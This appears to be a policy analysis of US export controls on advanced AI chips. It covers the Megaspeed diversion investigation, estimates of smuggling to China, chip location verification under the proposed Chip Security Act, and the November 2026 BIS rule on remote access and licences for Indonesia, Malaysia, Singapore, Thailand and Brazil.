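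The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, according to its joint statement with the Justice Department (2026). In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began a separate inquiry into several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. Singapore's home affairs minister said in CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* that an anonymous tip had prompted the inquiry and that no foreign government had asked for it.

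In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list in June. On 24 June BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive at the time, Alice Huang. Singapore's government first learned of American interest in the company through that visit, according to Financial Express' *Megaspeed breaks silence on Alice Huang* (2026). The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

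BIS did not list Megaspeed for another 17 months. White House and intelligence officials had pressed the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to act since autumn 2025, but he resisted because a listing might worsen trade tensions with China, according to Axios reporting cited in IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*. Commerce denied one reported exchange, in which Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, challenged Lutnick about the delay. But on 13 November 2026 Bessent complained publicly that his department, the State Department, the Department of War and the US Trade Representative had favoured a listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Three days later President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration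 Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026).

On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List.

One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Alibaba. It had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Alibaba called the listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

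Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that checks by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, though none of the three has publicly confirmed this. In November 2026 it said that it complied with US export controls and had hired outside lawyers to investigate the reports, according to Rediff's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left firm in 2025*. The two American departments announced no charges against Megaspeed in their joint statement. In February 2026 Singapore's police found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the server declarations, but they warned her for giving what they judged to be inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning. They are still investigating the company.

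The firmest physical evidence of diversion concerns a single rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. On 30 November Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled the rack, said it had traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that received the rack as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*. Gigabyte did not name the customer. It said it had held the necessary export permits and had signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations. Financing documents link the rack to a facility associated with Alice Huang, but the serial numbers do not show who moved it, and one rack proves little about the billions of dollars' worth of other hardware.

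Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for American AI chips to leave the country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The rack arrived after that date, so it should have needed a permit to leave. But The Rakyat Post reports that the government admits it lacks specific laws against the physical re-export of chips, so the permit rule may be hard to enforce.

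### How many chips have reached China

Published figures on chip smuggling measure different things, and the most concrete come from prosecutions. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, for allegedly sending China about $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. The Trump administration has charged 17 people in six such investigations. The charges remain allegations and cover only the networks that investigators found.

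The office of Senator Mike Rounds, quoted in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with transactions above $100 million each. That implies a minimum of $800 million in total, less than a third of the amount alleged in the Super Micro case alone. The $4.6 billion figure for Megaspeed covers imports and doesn't show how much, if any, went on to China.

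The largest estimate, over a million Nvidia chips since October 2022, comes from unnamed analysts cited in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, which gives no method or range. It covers Nvidia's downgraded chips, some of which Nvidia may have sold legally. At the H100 price of $25,000 used earlier, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case would equal about 100,000 chips, or fewer after subtracting the cost of the servers. The public figures therefore differ by a factor of ten or more.

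The number of smugglers matters more to other buyers than the number of smuggled chips. BIS can pursue a dozen large networks one by one, but it would need checks on whole countries to catch thousands of small resellers. The prosecutions suggest the trade is concentrated, which favours narrow enforcement. But large networks are easier to find, so small ones are probably underrepresented in court records.

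### What it takes to pursue one company

Each government in the Megaspeed case lacked information that someone else had. In March 2025 Singapore's home affairs minister asked the United States and Malaysia for records because Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders". The day Jensen Huang resigned, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026) set out the history of its inquiry in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, and complained that it had received limited information or assistance from American agencies. The ministry had repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 to help secure Super Micro's cooperation. Lawrence Wong, the prime minister, said more mildly in The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that not all the information Singapore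 requested had been "forthcoming". Gerut (2026), in *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend, says Megaspeed was ‘never’ its customer*, reports that Super Micro rejects the account of its cooperation and says Megaspeed was never its customer.

Malaysia's government knew even less, since it does not require a licence to import AI chips and data centres need not disclose who uses them. On 1 December its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Nvidia and the server makers already have much of this information, so sharing it would be an easy improvement.

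Partners also enforce their own laws rather than Washington's. Singapore does not enforce another country's unilateral export controls, so its police were investigating false declarations rather than diversion. Wong offered to share information so that the United States could enforce its controls itself. That requires people on the ground, and CSIS argues that BIS has too few. CSIS recommends more staff, more attachés in the places chips pass through, and better analysis of supply-chain data. The Senate has also passed a bill that would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines BIS collects because of their reports, and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Singapore's inquiry started with a tip, which supports the case for the bill.

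More staff would not have solved the Megaspeed problem, however. By the end of June 2025, BIS had requested the sales records, visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. The evidence may still have been thin, but a listing requires less proof than a criminal conviction, and at least four other departments thought the case was good enough. If the accounts of Bessent and Trump are right, the delay came from a political decision about China.

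Nvidia's "no sell" list took effect much faster, which will worry honest buyers as well as smugglers. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) advises companies that a supplier can cut off a customer without official notice or an entry on any public list. A wrongly suspected company may not learn what it is suspected of, and it has no government decision to challenge.

The official listing probably changed less. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips, because BIS left out a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods and TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan. However, Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that the worldwide foreign direct product rule already covers the most advanced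 chips, and that BIS will now presume denial when it reviews Megaspeed's license applications. The gap therefore seems confined to weaker chips.

### Did the delay lead to a broader rule?

BIS announced its rule on remote access and five countries on 16 November, a week before it listed Megaspeed, the company at the centre of the scandal. The rule restricted every non-American buyer of advanced chips in Malaysia and Singapore.

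The rule's authorship suggests a connection to the scandal. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Treasury had spent months trying to get Commerce to list a single company. Once the scandal weakened Lutnick, Treasury could push through a much broader measure.

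But Washington had wanted to restrict remote access long before November. The House had already passed a bill on it, and in January 2025 the Diffusion Rule had tried to limit the build-up of chips in Malaysia. Listing Megaspeed promptly would not have stopped Chinese companies from renting chips elsewhere. The new rule also covers Indonesia and Brazil, where none of the seven listed companies is based. The delay therefore probably explains the rule's timing better than its contents. The delay may have had more influence on the country licences, because BIS justified them by the risk of diversion. That argument would have been harder to make if BIS had a record of acting quickly against diverters.

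Other companies in Malaysia were hurt financially before the rule existed. Bankers told The Straits Times in mid-November that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stopped, and that they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power, whose data-centre arm is a partner of Nvidia, lost an eighth of its market value, or about $1.3 billion, in a week. Investors were guessing at both its exposure to Megaspeed and future American rules, so the controls do not account for the whole fall. One banker said that no lender would deal with a company once the United States opened an investigation into it. An honest data-centre owner therefore has good reason to want a cheap way to prove where its chips are.

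### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act for this purpose in May 2025. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and on 3 December the last congressional leader whose consent it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

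The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives Commerce up to a year to do so, compared with 180 days in the 2025 draft. Commerce chooses the method, but it must, as far as practicable, make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, and Commerce would study further safeguards.

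The table compares the three methods in the bill with disabling, which foreign buyers fear most.

| Method | What the US government learns | Can it stop the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the data centre | Which chips are there on that day | No |
| Declaration by the company | What the company reports | No |
| Location signal from the chip | Roughly where a connected chip is | No |
| Throttling or disabling | Nothing in itself | Yes |

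### How a chip can prove where it is

The strictest kind of location signal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, which identifies it, and sends it back. The server times the round trip. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so

distance ≤ (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond.

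If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, would pass easily. An answer from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. Servers in several cities narrow the area further, and none of them needs access to the customer's data.

The test gives only a maximum distance to the chip. A fast reply shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one shows very little about its location, because ordinary network traffic slows replies down. The test also depends on the key staying inside the chip, and CSIS notes that the 2025 draft did not specify what should happen if that protection failed.

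Money is not the main obstacle. CSIS estimates that the software update would cost under $1 million and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $25,000 a year per server, about the price of one H100. The same paper cites critics who warn of heavy engineering costs and design changes that take two to three years. Those warnings apply to new hardware features and matter much less if chips already in use need only new software.

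Chips that do not respond are a harder problem, because cloud companies do not run all their chips at once and some data centres have no outside connection for security reasons. Suppose honest companies hold 100,000 chips, of which 1% are switched off or disconnected on a given day, and smugglers hold another 100, none of which responds. Only 100 of the 1,100 unresponsive chips, or 9%, would be smuggled, and somebody would have to visit or telephone to find out which. That is still far less work than checking all 100,000, so location signals can help a small inspectorate, though inspectors would still be needed.

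A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. In March 2025, Singapore asked Malaysia whether the servers had stayed there. A location check could have answered that question, but it would not have shown whether Chinese customers were renting chips that never moved. People in the industry told The Straits Times that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

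### Nvidia's own tracking system

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

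On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require non-American "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The company will also continue to carry out its own inspections at customers' sites.

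This largely settles whether tracking is feasible, at least for customers who cooperate, but the requirement's reach is small. The 100,000 chips are less than 1% of the accelerators that American companies were on course to install in the United States alone by the end of 2025. The requirement also leaves out foreign banks, universities and government agencies that buy chips for their own use. It might not have covered the Malaysian buyer of the Shanghai rack, since Gigabyte has not said what kind of company that was. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, points out that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties or enforcement procedure, so a Malaysian neocloud that fails a check cannot know whether Nvidia will phone it or put it on the "no sell" list.

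### Whether buyers will trust a chip that reports on them

CSIS warns that such features could make American chips look like instruments of American regulation and give foreign rivals a selling point. Its main parallel is the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying it, partly because they worried about American control through its software. The paper also cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an encryption device backed by the National Security Agency that would have given the US government access to users' keys. Foreign firms responded by selling alternatives that they promoted as private.

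A location report is less intrusive than either parallel. It doesn't take away a buyer's control of the hardware, which F-35 buyers feared, or expose private messages, as the Clipper chip would have. Rising costs and a wish for autonomy also influenced the F-35 buyers. CSIS expects French, German, Dutch and Israeli chip designers to benefit from distrust of American products, but the foreign direct product rule would let Commerce demand the same mechanism from most of them.

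Disabling is a more serious worry than location reporting. When a chip reports its location, the worst immediate result for an honest buyer is usually an inspection or a refused order, and the installed chips keep running. If an outsider can disable the chip, owning it no longer protects the buyer from a sudden cut-off, so the loss L in the switching rule rises.

According to CSIS, the 2025 draft avoided any language that suggested a mandatory kill switch and prohibited features that could disable a chip "without due process". This is weaker than a flat ban because it would allow chips to be disabled after a legal procedure, possibly in an American court. The draft also provided for a study of additional mechanisms, including throttling, that the government could make mandatory within two years. A buyer in Jakarta who accepts location reports today therefore has reason to ask what the next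 update will contain. China's official complaint against the H20 in 2025 rested on a similar suspicion. If Washington has no plans to disable chips remotely, it would give up little by clearly banning the practice in statute, and the ban would do more for trust than further assurances from Nvidia.

Location checks could also make American supply more reliable. Washington requires licenses for whole countries partly because it cannot tell which buyers in them are honest. If a Malaysian company can prove every week that its chips are still in Johor, BIS has less reason to delay its next order. CSIS proposes that companies that volunteer for verification get American chips on streamlined terms, and that BIS reserve its penalties for companies that persistently break the rules.

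The argument depends on BIS giving something in return, which it has not yet done. The 2025 draft only allowed the commerce secretary to recommend changes to the export rules based on how well companies complied. Nvidia can require the software but cannot grant a licence. A Malaysian neocloud that installs Fleet Intelligence this month will still need the licence that BIS began requiring in November.

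## The November 2026 rule on remote access and five countries

The rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, combines two controls. One restricts data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The other requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. A Malaysian bank that buys chips for its own fraud checks is little affected by the rental control, but it now needs American permission for every advanced chip it orders.

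### Renting what they could not buy

Since October 2022 Chinese companies have been unable to buy the best American chips lawfully, but they could still rent them. A developer in Beijing could train a model over the internet on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Malaysia, without any chip entering China. In May 2025 BIS warned exporters that supplying a cloud company which trained models for Chinese firms was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq. The warning called for closer checks on certain customers but did not impose a general licence requirement.

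Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access would supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the amounts in H100 equivalents as about 1 million of 4.6 million (22%) in 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million (32%) in 2027. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the current share at about a fifth. The share is a third for computing that Chinese companies can use to train the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. These figures are modelled and subject to change; in April, ChinaTalk's estimate was more than a third of all China's computing.

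Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. US rules bar the sale of those chips to China, so the developers must have rented them or used smuggled ones.

### A limit of about 760 H100s

The rental control applies to any shipment of advanced chips to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or will do so. It covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. At 15,832 TPP for an H100, the limit is

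12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s,

or 95 servers with eight chips each. Four racks of Nvidia's GB300 system are enough to exceed it. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import more than twice as much each year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS was still telling exporters to concentrate on data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas five racks of the older GB200 system, which also exceed the new limit, use about 0.65 megawatts.

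WilmerHale explains that BIS adds up what all such customers receive at one data centre or across "linked data centers" that share workloads as a unified whole. An operator that rents Chinese companies 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta exceeds the limit if it runs the two sites as one pool, but not if it keeps them separate. A digital connection is enough to link them. The definition also makes evasion harder for the customer. A Chinese developer could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and use them to run finished models, but could not combine them for one large training run without linking the sites.

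A seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the Chinese customers, which under the EAR includes being aware of a high probability that they exist. BIS expects the seller to obtain the data centre's own customer checks, including whether Chinese persons directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre refuses or is unable to provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knew. Customers that act as intermediaries for Chinese companies also count. Holland & Knight gives the example of a customer from outside the embargoed countries that rents chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company.

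Data centres that already exceeded the limit when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule does not specify which prohibition an operator would break by continuing without a licence, so the immediate threat is to its next order of chips. BIS expects about a hundred extra licence applications a year, according to ChinaTalk, and will review them case by case.

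The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and video apps use to choose what to show a customer. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the computing must serve no other purpose. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* notes that the exception does not cover systems that include AI models that can generate content. A Chinese video app could therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Thailand to recommend clips, but the same system could not also write captions.

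The control also applies only outside the United States. Chips in a US data centre have not been exported, so a Chinese company can rent chips in Virginia that it could not rent in Johor without a licence. The rule therefore treats the same customer as a security problem only when the chips are abroad. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this inconsistency.

### Licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

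BIS justified the country licences by citing a "higher-than-normal" risk that chips would be diverted to China. According to National Law Review, it will review applications based on national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's export controls, and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. An individual buyer can do little about most of these factors. Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher in Singapore, told CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that Indonesia has no dedicated export-control law and that Thailand has not fully implemented its own. An Indonesian university could therefore secure its chips perfectly and still have a weaker application because of its country's laws.

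In the same document, BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its country caps and its exception for small orders. Under that exception, a Malaysian hospital could have imported about 1,700 H100s a year, but it now needs a licence for its first one. A large Malaysian cloud company would have competed for a national allowance of about 50,000 H100s and no longer faces a fixed cap. For these countries, the new rule is stricter on small buyers than the Diffusion Rule was, and possibly easier on large ones.

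Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need the country licence if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on the parties, products and quantities. They are still subject to the rental control, and WilmerHale finds no exception in it for data centres that American companies operate.

The rule also affects companies in the five countries that want to design their own advanced chips. A foundry generally cannot treat such a company's chips as uncontrolled unless BIS has approved or authorised the company as a designer. This makes it harder for a Singaporean or Brazilian company to avoid the licence requirement by replacing Nvidia's chips with its own.

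Buyers in other countries can't assume the list is final, because the commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The list also seems to have changed during drafting. A version reported in July 2025 by Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* covered only Malaysia and Thailand. Shortly before publication, The Information reported a list that included Norway and South Africa, neither of which is in the final rule, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Norway was one of the 18 favoured countries under the Diffusion Rule in January 2025. If the report was right, it came close to facing a licence requirement less than two years later.

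### Two companies that each want 2,000 chips

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company and an American hyperscaler each order 2,000 H100s for a data centre in Johor. The table shows what each company needs if it has no Chinese customers, if it rents 800 H100s to one Chinese customer, and if it then cuts that rental to 750. The 800 chips total about 12.7 million TPP, just above the limit, and the 750 chips total about 11.9 million, just below it.

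| Chinese customer | Malaysian operator | US hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|
| None | Country licence | No licence; supplier files monthly reports |
| Rents 800 H100s | Country licence and rental-control licence | Rental-control licence |
| Rents 750 H100s | Country licence | No licence; supplier files monthly reports |

In the second row, both companies need a licence for all 2,000 new chips, even if the Chinese customer will never use them, because the control depends on what the whole data centre provides. If the rental had begun before the rule was published, both would also need a licence by 17 February to continue it.

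The hyperscaler can avoid the licence by renting out 50 fewer chips. The Malaysian company can't avoid one even by dropping the customer altogether. An American company may therefore rent 750 H100s to a Chinese developer in Johor and receive new chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor with no Chinese business waits for permission. If the chips rent for $2 an hour and are busy three quarters of the time, a six-month wait would cost the Malaysian company

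2,000 × $2 × 0.75 × 4,380 hours ≈ $13 million

in revenue, about a quarter of the price of the chips at $25,000 each.

If the hyperscaler's sites are linked, it faces more risk than the table suggests, because the limit would apply to its Chinese customers across the whole network. It could exceed the limit without any single site coming close. The Malaysian company has one data centre, so it does not face this uncertainty.

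### A new reading of the 2023 rule

Since November 2023, companies have needed a licence to send advanced chips to third countries for entities whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The repeal of the Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether this still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that it did, including for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, such as Singapore (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

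In November BIS went much further, saying that the words "for an entity" also cover a shipment to someone else's data centre if a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power there. BIS also says that the words always had this meaning, and that companies that broke the requirement should report themselves.

Read this way, the older rule applies to different companies from the new one. A data centre with 1,000 H100s that rents 600 to a Chinese company is below the new rule's limit of 12 million TPP, but it is over the older rule's 50% threshold and may have been in violation since 2023. A data centre with 10,000 H100s that rents out 4,000 is below the 50% threshold but needs a licence under the new rule.

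The wording gives BIS a reasonable argument. If an operator orders 1,000 chips because a Chinese company has agreed to rent 900 of them, it is natural to say the chips are for the Chinese company. BIS would be regulating the shipment, not the rental. But National Law Review notes that the 2023 text did not expressly mention renting, and BIS had told companies that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The May 2025 statement also described training for Chinese companies as a red flag, which would be an odd description of something that already needed a licence.

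BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to cloud access, and WilmerHale infers that BIS apparently thought it needed the new power. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, according to Li (2026), *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law. An agency may support a law merely to remove doubt, but BIS's support for the bill, together with the earlier advice, makes it hard to believe that the rule was clear all along. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable", which seems fair.

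The new limit also raises the question of whether BIS has legal authority over how a chip already in a data centre is used. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods and technology, and BIS treats a change to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)". This is plausible when an operator hands its servers to another company, but less so when the operator keeps the chip in the same rack and only the remote customer changes. An operator could ask a court to decide, but it would be suing the agency whose permission it needs for its next order, so many will probably comply instead.

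Only companies that served Chinese customers have to worry about past violations. But a cloud company that followed BIS's earlier advice in 2024 is now supposed to consider reporting itself, which gives other companies, such as a buyer in Bangkok, less reason to rely on future reassurances from BIS on any subject.

### Shipments, loans and official replies

The market reacted before the rule existed. The Tech Portal, citing Reuters, reports that by 12 November Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve capacity in overseas data centres. By then, after the reports about Megaspeed, much of the lending to planned Malaysian data centres had stalled and YTL Power's shares had fallen. The rule added to this earlier shock, so its own effect is difficult to isolate.

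Two Singapore ministries responded on 17 November that they were studying the measure and exploring how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies", according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. They also said that Singapore did not condone companies using their connection with the country to evade other countries' export controls.

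Malaysia responded similarly. Its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November that the country "will comply" and that the trade ministry was in talks with Washington, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The government is drafting a law that would make data centres disclose their operators, locations, electricity use and number of imported GPUs, which would give the government some of the import records it now lacks.

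*US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (The Rio Times, 2026) had found no statement from Brazil's government by 17 November. The article, which the outlet's automated newsroom produced, also mentions an earlier Brazilian offer to trade minerals for chips. If that offer stands, Brazil may prefer to bargain for access, as the United Arab Emirates did.

These replies are weak evidence about trust in American chips. The rule has Commerce monitor countries that tolerate evasion and consider import restrictions against them, so a government that depends on exports to the United States would promise cooperation whatever it thought of the chips. Singapore's request for trusted access is slightly stronger evidence, because Singapore is asking for a better place within the American system, as the Baltic states did in 2025.

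The most serious disruption came in late November, when Nvidia told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story based on three people with knowledge of the matter. These sources did not know whether the halt was temporary. The halt was broader than the rule required. Sales to American-owned buyers required only a monthly report from the supplier, other buyers could apply for licences, and goods already on their way had up to 30 days to arrive under the old rules. It is unclear whether the halt covered American-owned data centres. Nvidia was probably being cautious while it worked out how to comply. Commenters had told BIS in 2022 that uncertain companies would do this.

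Cloud companies were uncertain too. In the same CNA story, an executive at one complained that BIS had given no guidance on applying for a licence, although the 90 days had already started. By early December BIS had posted answers to frequently asked questions and instructions for the reports that exempt American-owned buyers from the country licence.

Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. Bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project, and ByteDance may withdraw. The rule was meant to stop this kind of deal or at least require a license for it. The frozen loan was therefore close to the intended effect and should not count as harm to an uninvolved company, even though Aolani is not Chinese.

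The forecast damage to Malaysia's economy is small. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated on 19 November that the restrictions could reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in its worst case, in which data-centre operations are disrupted for six months and a quarter of current construction is postponed. The economy grew 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026. The effect on growth can be small even though data-centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year. Approved money is often spent later or not at all, and a data centre's most expensive parts are imported chips, which add little to domestic output when they arrive.

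Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expects demand to increasingly favour American customers and operators without Chinese links, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). The bank expects little harm to the builders it follows, because their clients are mostly Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Another bank, RHB, expects most chip orders for data centres already under construction to survive the next six to twelve months.

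Washington may have intended this shift. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Congress that allies could buy AI chips "provided they're run by an approved American data centre operator". Lutnick's department did not write the November rule, but the rule's exemption for American parent companies also favours American operators.

China's response could create another problem for Southeast Asian companies. In *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, Okun and Viterale note that in May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned companies that enforcing American restrictions on Huawei chips could violate its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. If Beijing applied the same reasoning to rented chips, a Singapore operator could break Chinese law by turning away a Chinese customer to comply with the American rule. The rule took effect on the day President Trump was due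 to meet Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen. An analyst at the trading platform eToro told CNA that the rule might give Washington a new bargaining chip, so a Malaysian operator planning around the February deadline has to consider that the US could drop the rule in a deal with China.

Enforcement is also uncertain because Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive about a week after the rule appeared. ChinaTalk reports that Trump pressured the board, and it doubts whether Commerce will now enforce the rule. In Congress, however, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), and several stricter chip bills are waiting for a vote.

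### The cost to companies without Chinese customers

The rental control itself is fairly well targeted. It depends on who uses the computing power, it applies equally in Munich and Kuala Lumpur, and the limit lets a Chinese company rent a modest amount. Operators with no Chinese customers still have to check who owns their customers and give the results to their suppliers. That could be awkward for a small cloud company whose customers are partly owned by investment funds, but banks and exporters are used to such checks.

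Most of the avoidable harm comes from the country licence. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore adviser to AI companies, told CNA that it would affect anyone who wanted to own chips, including telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects. It would apply to them even if they had no Chinese customers. They are also harmed by Nvidia's halt in shipments and by lenders who will not release money until they know when the chips will arrive.

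These buyers probably account for a minority of the chips in Malaysia. People in the industry say about half of the country's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, and Amir says Western companies dominate among its hyperscalers. But the remainder includes the public bodies and domestic companies that BIS presumably has in mind when it promises to promote American technology abroad.

BIS has a good reason not to exempt small orders automatically. The rack that Gigabyte traced from Shanghai to a Malaysian customer would have fitted easily within the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception, and smugglers can also divide a large order among several companies. Using American ownership as the test of trust is harder to defend. An American parent is easier to prosecute, but the largest alleged smuggling case involves a co-founder of an American server maker. BIS could instead have listed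 approved Malaysian and Singaporean buyers, as it did for the Emirates in July, or exempted those willing to prove where their chips were.

Whether the rule is worth this harm depends partly on how much it benefits the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule could extend the American lead by about six months if Commerce enforces it. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in training power at about 16 to 1, yet finds that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, partly because Chinese developers train smaller models on the output of larger ones. Taking away rented chips should slow these developers, but perhaps by less than the chips' share of China's computing suggests. Nearly all of the benefit would come from the rental control, and the country licence would help only by preventing smuggling.

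The easiest response for a Malaysian research institute is to rent from an American cloud company, which can still import chips without a country licence. Hendrichs therefore expects AI use in the region to continue. Renting makes sense if the main problem is delay, but it leaves the institute more exposed to a sudden interruption than owning chips would. RHB's analyst thinks cloud companies may spread future orders among several chip suppliers. Buying from AMD as well as Nvidia may get them better prices and shorter queues, but they will need the same licence for both.

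## Huawei's bids in Malaysia and Egypt

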